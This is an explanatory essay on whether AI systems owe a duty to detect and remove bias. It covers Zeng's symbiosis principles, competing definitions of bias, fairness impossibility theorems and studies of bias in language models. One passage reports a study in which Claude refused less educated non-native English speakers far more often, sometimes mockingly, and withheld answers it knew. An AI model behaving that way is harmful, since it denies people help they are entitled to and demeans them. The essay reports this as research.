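# Whether AI systems have a duty to detect and correct bias in their interactions with people

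## The principle and where it comes from

Conversational AI systems advise people, teach them and help them write, relying on assumptions about the person they are talking to. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system judges or treats people that the task does not justify. Most AI ethics codes hold the builders and users of a system responsible for preventing it. A few require the AI system itself to keep bias out of its dealings with people and to find and remove whatever bias it produces.

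Suppose two people send a chatbot the same message, identical except for the signature. It says that the writer has an accounting degree and four years at a mid-sized firm, and asks what to do next. Greg is advised to apply for finance manager posts and gets a paragraph on negotiating salary. Maria is advised to look into bookkeeping certificates and employers with flexible hours, though she never mentioned hours. Both answers are polite and passably useful, and neither person will see the other's. A single pair would prove little, since a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, but if the pattern held over hundreds of pairs, the name would be the only remaining explanation. Under the principle, the chatbot should not let Maria's name affect its advice, and if it does, it should notice and correct the answer.

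### The texts of 2018 and 2023

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI governance, wrote the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles in 2018. His research centre lists him as their author in *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*. Companies, governments and learned societies were all publishing such lists at the time. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 of them: 13 from academic and non-profit bodies, 4 from governments and 10 from industry. They chose ten topics and gave each a set of keywords, with "bias" under fairness beside "discrimination" and "prejudice". They then used a program to add words of similar meaning and checked which topics each list touched on. Zeng's own principles touched on eight of the ten topics, tying for seventh place, but ranked sixteenth on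 keywords because they went into little detail.

This kind of count doesn't distinguish lists that make engineers responsible for avoiding bias from lists that make the AI itself responsible. The three authors also found that most of the 27 lists didn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in every cognitive ability, or superintelligence, which would surpass them. They thought the drafters had focused too narrowly on human benefit, and recommended a "harmonious" design that would treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

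Zeng carried out that programme five years later with two colleagues. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) sets out rules for a society that humans would share with artificial beings at least as intelligent as themselves. Under the seventh of its eleven rules for AGI and superintelligence, such systems must not bring bias into their understanding of people or their interactions with them. The rule also tells them to engage with people on their own initiative in order to "eliminate potential bias and misunderstanding".

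Read strictly, this rule does not cover Greg and Maria's chatbot. The drafters place the vast majority of current AI in a lower class, "machine intelligence", which they describe as inanimate computing. In their scheme, only AGI and superintelligence "have life", and the bias rule applies only to them. Zeng has kept to this view, and *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still held that current AI processes information without really understanding anything. Applying the rule to today's chatbots therefore extends it. The extension seems reasonable because the rule names interpreting people and responding to them, and chatbots already do both, at least in a working sense. An observer can check whether they do so evenly without deciding whether they are alive.

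### Harmony

Both documents are based on the value of harmony. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng traces it to Confucian thought of about 500 BCE and presents it as widening circles: harmony within the self, the family and government, then among races and countries, and finally between humans and AI. He relates it to the Japanese *wa*, a peaceful unity whose members put the continuation of the group above their personal interests, and to the African philosophy of Ubuntu, whose motto is "I am because we are". China's national AI principles of 2019 also open with "harmony and friendliness", in DigiChina's *Translation*. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, considered this attention to how humans and AI shape each other unique in a field that otherwise centres on humans.

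Confucian writers distinguish harmony, which requires differences, from sameness. In an interview with Jia (*Yi Zeng*, 2020), Zeng cited the traditional phrase "be in Harmony, yet be different" as his guide for coordinating AI governance among cultures.

This background explains some features of the bias rule that would look odd in a Western fairness code. A regulator usually treats bias as a wrong that the owner of a tool does to a third party. Zeng and his co-drafters treat it as a fault in a relationship between two parties, so they pair it with misunderstanding and propose more contact as the remedy, where a regulator might ask for an audit. The ideal also has a weakness, because people can keep the peace by leaving a grievance unspoken. A group whose members put its continuation above their own interests, as in Zeng's account of *wa*, may not welcome someone who complains of unfair treatment.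 The demand to *eliminate* bias works against this tendency, since a system cannot meet it just by keeping the peace.

If bias is a fault in a relationship, either side can commit it, and the 2023 document has a matching rule for humans. They should not be "prejudiced and discriminate against other higher intelligent lives", and people who have enhanced their own intelligence should not look down on those who have not. Humans need only refrain from prejudice, while AGI must also work to remove existing bias. The document does not explain this difference alongside the two rules, but a later rule on mutual trust suggests that the more capable party has the heavier duty, since "higher-level intelligent beings" are expected to take the lead in building communication with others. As creators, humans are separately responsible for "checking and verifying" the beings they build.

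Zeng's later work complicates this arrangement. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng maintains that aligning AI with human values is not enough and that human values must themselves adapt. Zeng and colleagues want humans and AI to shape their shared values together. An AI system would then help set the standard by which others judge it to be biased. The 2025 paper partly guards against this by grounding outside oversight in an ultimate decision by humans, but it does not work out what happens when the humans and the system disagree about whether an answer was unfair.

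### What the rule asks for

The rule has several parts, and a system could satisfy one while failing another. *Understanding* concerns what the system infers about a person. It may infer from the name Maria that the person is a woman, then that she is a mother, and then that she wants shorter hours. *Interacting* concerns how the system treats her. It might make all those guesses and still give Maria the same advice as Greg, or make none of them and write to her in a more condescending tone.

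Not introducing bias is a negative duty, a duty to refrain. The second half of the rule adds a positive duty, a duty to act. Zeng, Lu and Sun use the word "eliminate" rather than "detect" or "correct", but a system must find a bias and correct it in order to eliminate it. "Eliminate" also sets a stricter standard, because a system that did its best to detect bias but missed some would still have failed to eliminate it.

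They propose detecting and correcting bias through conversation, which works better in some cases than others. If the chatbot had asked Maria what she wanted from her next job, it would have dropped its guess about flexible hours. But Maria cannot report that Greg got better advice, because she does not know that he did. A single conversation can clear up a misunderstanding about one person, but it cannot reveal a bias that appears only across thousands of conversations.

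The rule also does not specify whose "potential bias" it covers. Its heading, "Avoid Bias and Misunderstanding of Humans", points to generated bias, which is bias that the AI system itself produces in an interaction. The wording could also cover prejudices that the person brings. The narrower reading is safer, since the wider one would have an AI system correct its users' opinions.

### A sentence addressed to the machine

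The rule is unusual because its grammatical subject is "AGI and Superintelligence". In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide published the following year, the equivalent principle applies to "the designers and users of AI systems", who should make mitigating bias a priority. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), for which Zeng was lead drafter, are likewise for the people who research, develop and apply AI.

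He was not the first to address AI systems themselves. According to the survey by Zeng and colleagues, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence did so in 2017, when it required AI to follow its ethical guidelines "in the same manner as the members" in order to become a member, or "quasi-member", of society. By contrast, the engineers' association IEEE wanted AI always to be subordinate to human judgement and control, and IBM did not expect its systems to attain consciousness or independent agency.

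The 2023 document is less of an outlier than the sentence alone suggests. It introduces the eleven rules as ones that "the design and implementation" of AGI and superintelligence should uphold. Since people do the designing, the rule can be read as a specification for how they should build these systems to behave. Zeng's remarks to Jia fit that reading. He said that mistakes on the AI side need correcting, "but the key" is that researchers have ethical awareness when they design the technology. He also wanted regulation to cover both the researchers and their products. The wording cannot settle whether a machine could owe anything in its own right.

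Engineers now routinely write such sentences for practical reasons. *SALMON* (2023) describes a training method in which a second model scores a chatbot's answers against written principles. One of these is that the AI "should not produce content that is offensive, discriminatory, or prejudiced in nature", whether openly or through subtext. The training principles in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) are direct orders to generate responses that draw on diverse and inclusive sources, treat humans with dignity, and show no jealousy towards humans. Instructions like these can change how a model behaves whether or not it can have duties.

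### How an answer takes shape, and where bias gets in

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can produce text. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greg's name and Maria's name are part of the preceding text, so the difference between them can change the probability of every word that follows, even if nobody wrote a rule about women and bookkeeping.

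The probabilities come first from the training data. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that the words people wrote become more probable. If writers have more often put women's names near part-time work, the model will tend to reproduce the link. Zeng likewise told Jia that data on social behaviour may carry the prejudice of the society they come from. Drawing on the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, Zeng and colleagues say that AI has neither good nor evil in it before training, but has both after training on human data.

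Such an inherited bias can be hard to see because it looks like common sense. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, an account of a talk by Zeng, reports his observation that a generative model asked about the relationship between ants and people generally lists the ways people can use ants, as medicine, food or feed. Few readers would notice the bias in that answer, because most of them share it.

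After this stage, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on human preferences. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those verdicts, then adjust the first to give answers that score well, so it learns the raters' tastes. If the raters found the flexible-hours answer considerate, training would make the model more likely to give it. Another AI model now often does the raters' work, and the model being trained picks up its leanings in the same way. Developers can also train against prejudice at this point, as with *SALMON*'s principle on discriminatory content. Zeng and colleagues call the approach "very misleading" as a way to make AI moral, because they think a system cannot know good from evil without understanding. Their objection is about whether the system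 understands morality, so it doesn't settle whether such training makes the answers to Greg and Maria more alike.

The third influence comes from the operator, the company that builds a product on the model. Operators place instructions ahead of the conversation, usually where the user can't see them. A careers website might tell the model to suggest options that suit the customer's stage of life. This harmless-sounding instruction can lead the model to guess the customer's stage of life when the customer has given only a name.

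The fourth is stored memory, the notes that some systems keep on a user and insert into later conversations. A note that Maria hopes to run a finance department would improve the answer she gets, but a note that she once asked about school pick-up times might lead the system to emphasize flexible hours again months later, without showing her why. And if the system saves its own guess that she wants part-time work, that guess will look like a fact about her in the next conversation.

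Different parties control these four points. The developer chooses the data and runs the preference training, the operator writes the instructions, and the memory depends on the product's design and on what the user can inspect or delete. Most of this is fixed by the time Maria types her question. The system still controls how it interprets her message, whether it asks her anything, and what it writes next.

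## What counts as bias and what does not

Greg and Maria received different advice, but a difference alone does not make bias. If Maria had written that she wanted fewer hours, the answer she received would have served her well. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define the term in its most neutral sense as systematic deviation from some norm or standard. Whether an answer is biased then depends on the norm, and people who use the word have at least four in mind. An encyclopedia entry by Birhane (2026), *Algorithmic Bias*, covers most of them: "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes". That breadth suits a survey of a field but is less useful to a system that has to decide whether to rewrite an answer, since an inaccurate answer and an unjust one need different repairs.

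### Four senses of the word

Statisticians call an estimate biased when it tends to err in one direction. A chatbot that puts every salary ten per cent too low is biased in this sense, but it treats nobody worse than anybody else, and adjusting the numbers fixes the problem. An estimate can also fit the data and still be objectionable. Fazelpour and Danks use the example of a university that trains a model on past students' records to predict who will succeed. If racism at the university held some students back, the model will learn to predict less success for students like them. Its predictions match the records, but that does not settle whether the university may act on them.

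A second sense of bias is unjustified unequal treatment, which is what happened to Maria. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) quotes Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition of biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". The word "unfairly" means that a system can treat people differently without being biased when there is a good reason.

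Equal treatment can produce unequal results, which American lawyers call disparate impact. Suppose a university awards financial aid according to predicted first-year grades. It applies one rule to everyone, but if minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, they will get less aid than they would under a rule based on second-year grades.

Finally, a system can demean a group without denying anyone anything. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) uses Crawford's 2017 distinction between allocational harms, which deprive a group of opportunities or resources, and representational harms, which include stereotyping, denigration and under-representation. If Greg asks for an office joke and gets one about women who cannot add, the joke demeans women even though he has lost nothing and Maria is not in the conversation. Most of the technical work has been on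 stereotyping. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language technology, lists some fifty papers whose techniques deal with stereotyping and four whose techniques deal with allocational harms.

Zeng, Lu and Sun's rule concerns how a system understands and deals with people, so the relevant meaning of "bias" for the duty is unjustified unequal treatment. From here on, "bias" has this narrow sense, not the wide sense that covers all four meanings.

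The choice changes what the chatbot must correct in its answer to Maria. Suppose surveys found that women in accounting want flexible hours more often than men. A statistician would then see no error, on average, in the chatbot's guess. Someone concerned with results would want to know how the two careers turned out, and might favour giving Maria different advice from Greg if it narrowed the gap between them. Someone concerned with portrayal could accept the bookkeeping advice if it was worded respectfully. The treatment sense identifies what went wrong, which is that the chatbot pointed Maria to a smaller job than Greg on the same facts.

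An accurate generalisation about a group does not always justify treating its members differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airport security. Passengers differ in how likely they are to carry something forbidden, yet everyone's bag is scanned, and people see that as fair. The case against relying on a generalisation is even stronger in a conversation, because the chatbot can ask the person directly.

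The narrow sense has a drawback, since a system could treat everyone alike and ignore results it could easily foresee. Suppose employers react badly when women bargain hard over pay. The definition partly addresses this because it counts a difference as bias only when the task does not justify it. The task is to give Maria advice that will work for her, so the chatbot may warn her about the reaction without giving Greg the same warning. It has no further duty to even out two careers that depend mostly on employers. As for the joke, the definition covers how a system judges people as well as how it treats them. A chatbot that insults everybody equally has some other fault, but it is biased if it mocks women's arithmetic and declines to mock men's.

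### Why a system cannot remove every bias

Even under the narrow sense of bias, two reasonable demands for equal treatment can conflict mathematically. Suppose a tutoring assistant talks with two groups of 100 pupils each and flags those who need extra help. Half the pupils in one group need help, compared with a fifth in the other. Teachers want a flag to be equally reliable in both groups and the assistant's mistakes to fall equally on both.

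Four quantities describe how it performs in a group:

- *p*, the prevalence or base rate, is the share of pupils who need help.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged pupils who really need help.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of pupils needing help whom the assistant misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of pupils *not* needing help whom it flags anyway.

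Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation links all four. In a group of N pupils, pN need help. The assistant catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. Since correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, each one comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags on average. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. To get the false positive rate, divide that number by the (1 − p)N pupils who do not need help. N cancels, leaving:

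FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the assistant has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Half need help | A fifth need help |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who need help | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Missed pupils | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Pupils who do not need help | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

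A pupil who is doing fine is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group (20%) as in the second (5%). The teachers could insist on a 5% rate in both groups, but if flags must still be right 80% of the time, the assistant may then catch only 10 of the 50 struggling pupils in the first group. They could instead accept a 20% rate in both, but the assistant would then wrongly flag 16 pupils in the second group as well as the 16 it flags correctly, so only half of its flags there would be right.

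Which group has a grievance depends on what happens to those who are flagged. Chouldechova notes that a high score sometimes brings a benefit rather than the expected penalty. If flagged pupils move to a lower set, pupils in the first group will complain about being wrongly flagged, but if flagged pupils get popular free lessons, the second group may complain instead.

The equation came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of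 black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that about 70% of the pupils who score 0.7 in each group should need help. The second is that pupils who need help should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that pupils who do not need help should too. No method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly. A method can come close to meeting all three only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it also applies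 to scores given by a human teacher.

The conflict disappears if base rates are equal, because *p* is then the same for both groups, or if prediction is perfect, because there are then no errors. For Chouldechova's equation alone, a slightly weaker condition is enough. If every flag is correct, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the assistant misses some pupils. Kleinberg and colleagues require more because their calibration condition also covers pupils with low scores. Better information therefore helps, and a conversational system can gather more of it before it decides. If a few extra questions raised the PPV to 0.95 and cut the FNR to 0.05, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 15 percentage points to under 4.

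Where the conflict remains, somebody has to choose, and philosophers disagree about how. The principle "treat like cases alike" does not settle the choice, because two pupils can be alike in their needs or in their scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden thinks calibration is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, since without it the same score would be different evidence for different groups. Babic and Johnson King compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, and treat a difference as initial evidence that the decision-maker cares less about one group. The tutoring assistant does well by their measure because it wrongly flags one pupil for every pupil it misses in both groups, despite the fourfold gap in false positive rates.

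Green and Hu argue that treating a clash between statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They may be right about fairness, which could depend on things no error rate measures, such as why more pupils in one group need help. But if unequal reliability and unequal error rates both count as bias, the arithmetic means that removing one often creates the other. A literal demand to remove all bias then can't be met, and whoever gives the instruction has to specify which kind matters more.

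The tutoring assistant is also an easy case because it involves one task and two known groups. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs (2024)* argues that general-purpose language models face further obstacles. Developers cannot simply hide sensitive traits from these models, because the training text is unstructured and contains those traits throughout. One model serves many populations and purposes, which call for different standards of fairness. Developers also combine several models into one product, which may be unfair even if each model is fair on its own.

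### When equal treatment is the mistake

Designers cannot avoid these choices by having the system ignore groups, because group differences sometimes matter to the answer. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) studied difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently where the facts or the law call for it. They reviewed 37 earlier bias benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models, and classed 32 of them as built on the assumption that a fair model ignores group differences.

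Their own suite has eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half the questions and the same in the other half. Four benchmarks test knowledge of the religious make-up of countries, the demographic make-up of occupations, American discrimination law, and which religious minorities could claim asylum. The other four depend on values and cover which assumptions about people do more harm, which offensive remarks do more harm, when to recruit more people from an under-represented group, and who should avoid using another culture's symbols.

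Wang and colleagues gave each model two scores. The difference awareness score is how often the model picks the right group on questions that call for a distinction. The contextual awareness score falls when the model draws distinctions where it should draw none. It is the number of correct answers from the first score, divided by that number plus the number of these unwarranted distinctions. Random guessing scores a third on both.

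Researchers tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked almost perfectly fair on two older tests, scoring 0.95 or more, but seldom passed 0.75 on either of two new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but no better on difference awareness.

Anti-bias instructions lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, most of all on the value questions. The team tested four instructions from earlier research on three of the larger models. One was "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Some correct answers became false. For example, a model that had recognised women's over-representation in an occupation would, after the instruction, deny that either sex was over-represented. In a similar case from open conversation,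 in January 2025, the team asked Google's Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes, and it suggested Benedict Cumberbatch. Instructions that encouraged more attention to difference raised difference awareness on the value questions but generally lowered contextual awareness.

The low scores on value questions call for some caution. A person who opposes affirmative action would answer that no group needs extra recruitment, and the benchmark would mark that wrong. A model could also score low because it leans towards a different view, even if it recognises the difference between groups. Wang and colleagues accept this and invite users to choose benchmarks that match their own values. The objection doesn't apply to the factual benchmarks, although the legal one reflects only American law as it stood at the end of 2024.

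Newer models still struggle with some of these questions. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave samples of them to 13 models in 22 layouts, varying how the options appeared and whether the answer or the reasoning came first. GPT-5.5 scored between 0.85 and 0.90 for difference awareness on the make-up of occupations, but only between 0.14 and 0.40 on harmful assumptions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.51 and 0.64. GPT-5.5 usually missed the right distinction on the harmful-assumption questions, though it hardly ever drew a wrong one, since its contextual awareness there stayed above 0.95. A trivial change of layout could more than double its difference-awareness score on these questions, which is a reason not to rely on any single score.

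Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, retested how anti-bias requests affect GPT-5.6-Luna. After the model answered each question, they asked again in three ways, two requesting an unbiased answer and one only repeating the question. On average, difference awareness fell from 76.8% to 24.8% on affirmative action and from 39.8% to 11.6% on cultural appropriation.

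Their accuracy figures show that these two drops differ. On affirmative action, the model's accuracy on questions that call for *equal* treatment rose from roughly 44% to 91%, so asking again mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other, and overall accuracy fell only from 60.4% to 57.7%. On cultural appropriation, the model was already right on about 96% of the equal-treatment questions, so it had little room to improve on them, and overall accuracy fell from 67.9% to 55.7%.

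Zhang and colleagues suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They therefore had models decide whether group membership mattered before answering. GPT-5.6-Luna's difference awareness on affirmative action rose to 89.7%, but the model decided that group membership mattered in 96.7% of the questions, when the correct share was half. Overall accuracy fell to 51.9%. The researchers allowed only one-token answers, so a model with room to reason might do better.

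*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can tell when group differences should affect a decision. For example, a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, but a manager hiring a software engineer should not consider ethnicity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that group differences mattered in 88.6% of the questions, when they did in only 50.2%. Training it on correct decisions improved its accuracy but made its explanations more harmful. Before training, it wrongly answered that identity should not count in the diocese case. Afterwards, it answered correctly but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. The decision was now justified, but the explanation demeaned non-Catholics, which a check of the decision alone would have missed.

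### Three hard cases

Suppose the official label of a sleeping drug gives women a lower starting dose than men. If a woman and a man ask a chatbot how much to take and it gives them different doses, the difference is not bias, because sex affects which dose is safe. Treating them identically by giving both the men's dose could harm the woman. But the label justifies only the difference in dose. If the chatbot also explains to the man how the drug works but only tells the woman to see her doctor, that part of the answer is biased. The label also justifies different doses only if the chatbot knows each user's sex. If it has only a first name, it should give the doses for both women and men.

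Religious dietary requests raise a different problem, because the same rule can burden people very unequally. Wang and colleagues include a legal question about a clothing shop that forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads. The shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, such as wearing a hijab. Suppose a user planning a staff lunch tells a chatbot that one colleague eats only halal food and another dislikes mushrooms. If the chatbot suggested that both eat around the food they avoid, it would treat them alike but leave the first without lunch. It should plan for the halal meal because the user mentioned it. If it removed pork from the menu only because a guest's name was Ahmed, it would be guessing at his religion. And if it accepted the halal request at once but asked a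 Jewish user to justify a kosher one, it would be treating like cases differently.

A reply adapted to a child is easier to defend. When a nine-year-old asks why the moon changes shape, short sentences and a comparison with a torch and a ball are better than orbital geometry, because an explanation fails if the listener cannot follow it. Age matters here only as a clue to what the child will understand. If the child asks for the full version, the chatbot no longer has a reason to withhold it. The same reply would be hard to justify for an adult who writes in halting English. That adult might benefit from plainer vocabulary but not from a simpler account of the moon, because halting English is weak evidence of what someone knows about astronomy.

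## Bias in how a system understands a person

A chatbot that simplifies its explanation of the moon for an adult with halting English has used the person's grammar to infer how much they know. Chatbots seldom mention such inferences, so people rarely get a chance to correct them.

Other clues work the same way. A first name suggests a person's sex and often their ethnicity, religion or age, while dialect and spelling suggest where they grew up and how long they stayed at school. People also mention facts about themselves, and stored memory carries those facts into later conversations. A clue can change a model's answer without the model labelling the user, though the model may also form labels. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) describes earlier research that recovered users' age, gender and ethnicity from a Llama model's internal activity,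 though only from conversations the model had generated.

### What a model can guess

People reveal a good deal even when they don't describe themselves. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analyzes the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated them and stated their age, gender and country. The researchers removed the messages in which people described themselves and asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to guess these traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a person's history usually held most of the signal for gender and country.

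The model mistook half of the women for men, placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of its explanations and found four stereotypes: it associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. It could therefore mistake a Nigerian woman who writes software and is fluent in English for an American man.

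The researchers told that model to guess. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for a user's race and let them answer "unknown". GPT-5.2 recognised Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect and less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. With no clue, it answered "unknown", whereas two smaller open models labelled nearly everyone White. The two studies are compatible, since months of chat about work and family reveal more about gender and country than a short prompt reveals about race.

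### Names matter less than they did

For the largest study of names, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI took 1.1 million opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different first name. ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats at the time, often because its memory feature had saved one. The researchers had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers and judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Some pairs fit a stereotype by chance, so the researchers subtracted the pairs that fit it in reverse.

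The study found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. On a random sample of messages, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than one pair of answers in a thousand. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and it exceeded 2% when users asked the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for a story. Before preference training, the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times as large. Such training can therefore make the answers to Greg and Maria more alike, whether or not it improves the model's understanding of morality.

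One in a thousand answers is still a lot for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Outsiders cannot rerun the study because the conversations are private. The findings on race are also less reliable than those on gender, because GPT-4o's judgments matched human opinion closely on gender (a correlation of 0.86) but poorly when comparing Hispanic and White names (0.34).

Later studies by outside researchers had similar results. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two open models, and the answers for Black and White names were nearly equal on average. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of signalling a user's identity on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1. Across 24 combinations of a task with a trait such as gender or age, a name in the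 hidden instructions produced significant differences in only one, while a user's own statement of identity produced them in 20.

So Maria's name alone would probably affect a model's answers less today than in the opening example, and saying "I am a woman" would affect them more. Weeber and colleagues suspect that models treat the statement as a request for a tailored answer. Some of the resulting gaps were large. When users stated their age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older people and told them to seek medical attention over ten percentage points more often. On some tasks, the models were at least five points less accurate for non-binary people than for men.

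### Dialect, schooling and English

Models have been slower to improve on prejudice about how people write. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. The prompts never mentioned race, and in one version of the test each pair of tweets had the same meaning. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its top five adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant".

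Hofmann and colleagues also staged imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Training on human feedback had improved what models said openly about African Americans but had not significantly changed the hidden associations. The models were judging a third person, through forced choices that a reasonable court would not offer. A chatbot that links a dialect with ignorance might still give its speakers good advice.

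The study by Tonneau and colleagues comes closer to that situation because the dialect belongs to the user who wants advice. They had a model translate requests into African American English and a native speaker check the results. In six of nine combinations of model and task, dialect shifted the gap between Black and White users in the opposite direction from most other clues. The open model OLMo-2 never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. The wording changed its answers without any detectable prediction about race. Part of the reason may be the prompt's reading level, which significantly predicted the answer for every model and task.

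People with less schooling or weaker English may also get less accurate answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers, and accuracy fell most for users who were both. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant.

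Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. By the researchers' count, about 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. In one, Claude said that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude gave other users the right answer, so it was withholding knowledge it had. Most of the biographies were model-written caricatures, which probably exaggerated the effect, and all three models are now old. But *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) also reports that irrelevant facts about a user make answers less accurate and less complete, even though the model's underlying knowledge stays intact.

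### Earlier conversations and stored profiles

Real conversations mix these clues. Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had with various chatbots and placed each one before a new question to Llama 3 or Qwen3. The questions covered medicine, law, state benefits, politically charged facts and salaries, and the person's identity should never have affected the answer. On some topics, the models gave significantly different answers to more than half the questions depending on whether the person in the earlier conversation was Black or White, or female or male. Chance alone would produce such differences in about one question in twenty.

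The average effects were often small. The largest salary gap was just over $400, and the gaps did not always favour the expected groups. Llama 3, for example, recommended higher salaries for women than for men. The medical results are more worrying, because both models were less likely to advise older people to see a doctor for the same symptoms. People of different ages and backgrounds also talk about different things, and some state their identity outright, so the study cannot separate the effects of how people write from those of what they say.

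Developers deliberately add a stored profile of the user to improve a system's answers, but it can make them worse. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with and without a user profile in memory. Nine reviewers first helped remove questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background. Most of the scenarios are about someone other than the user. In one, Kevin receives an unexpected promotion, and the correct answer is that he feels joy. The researchers use this scenario to illustrate how the user's profile can shift a model's answer to pride or relief.

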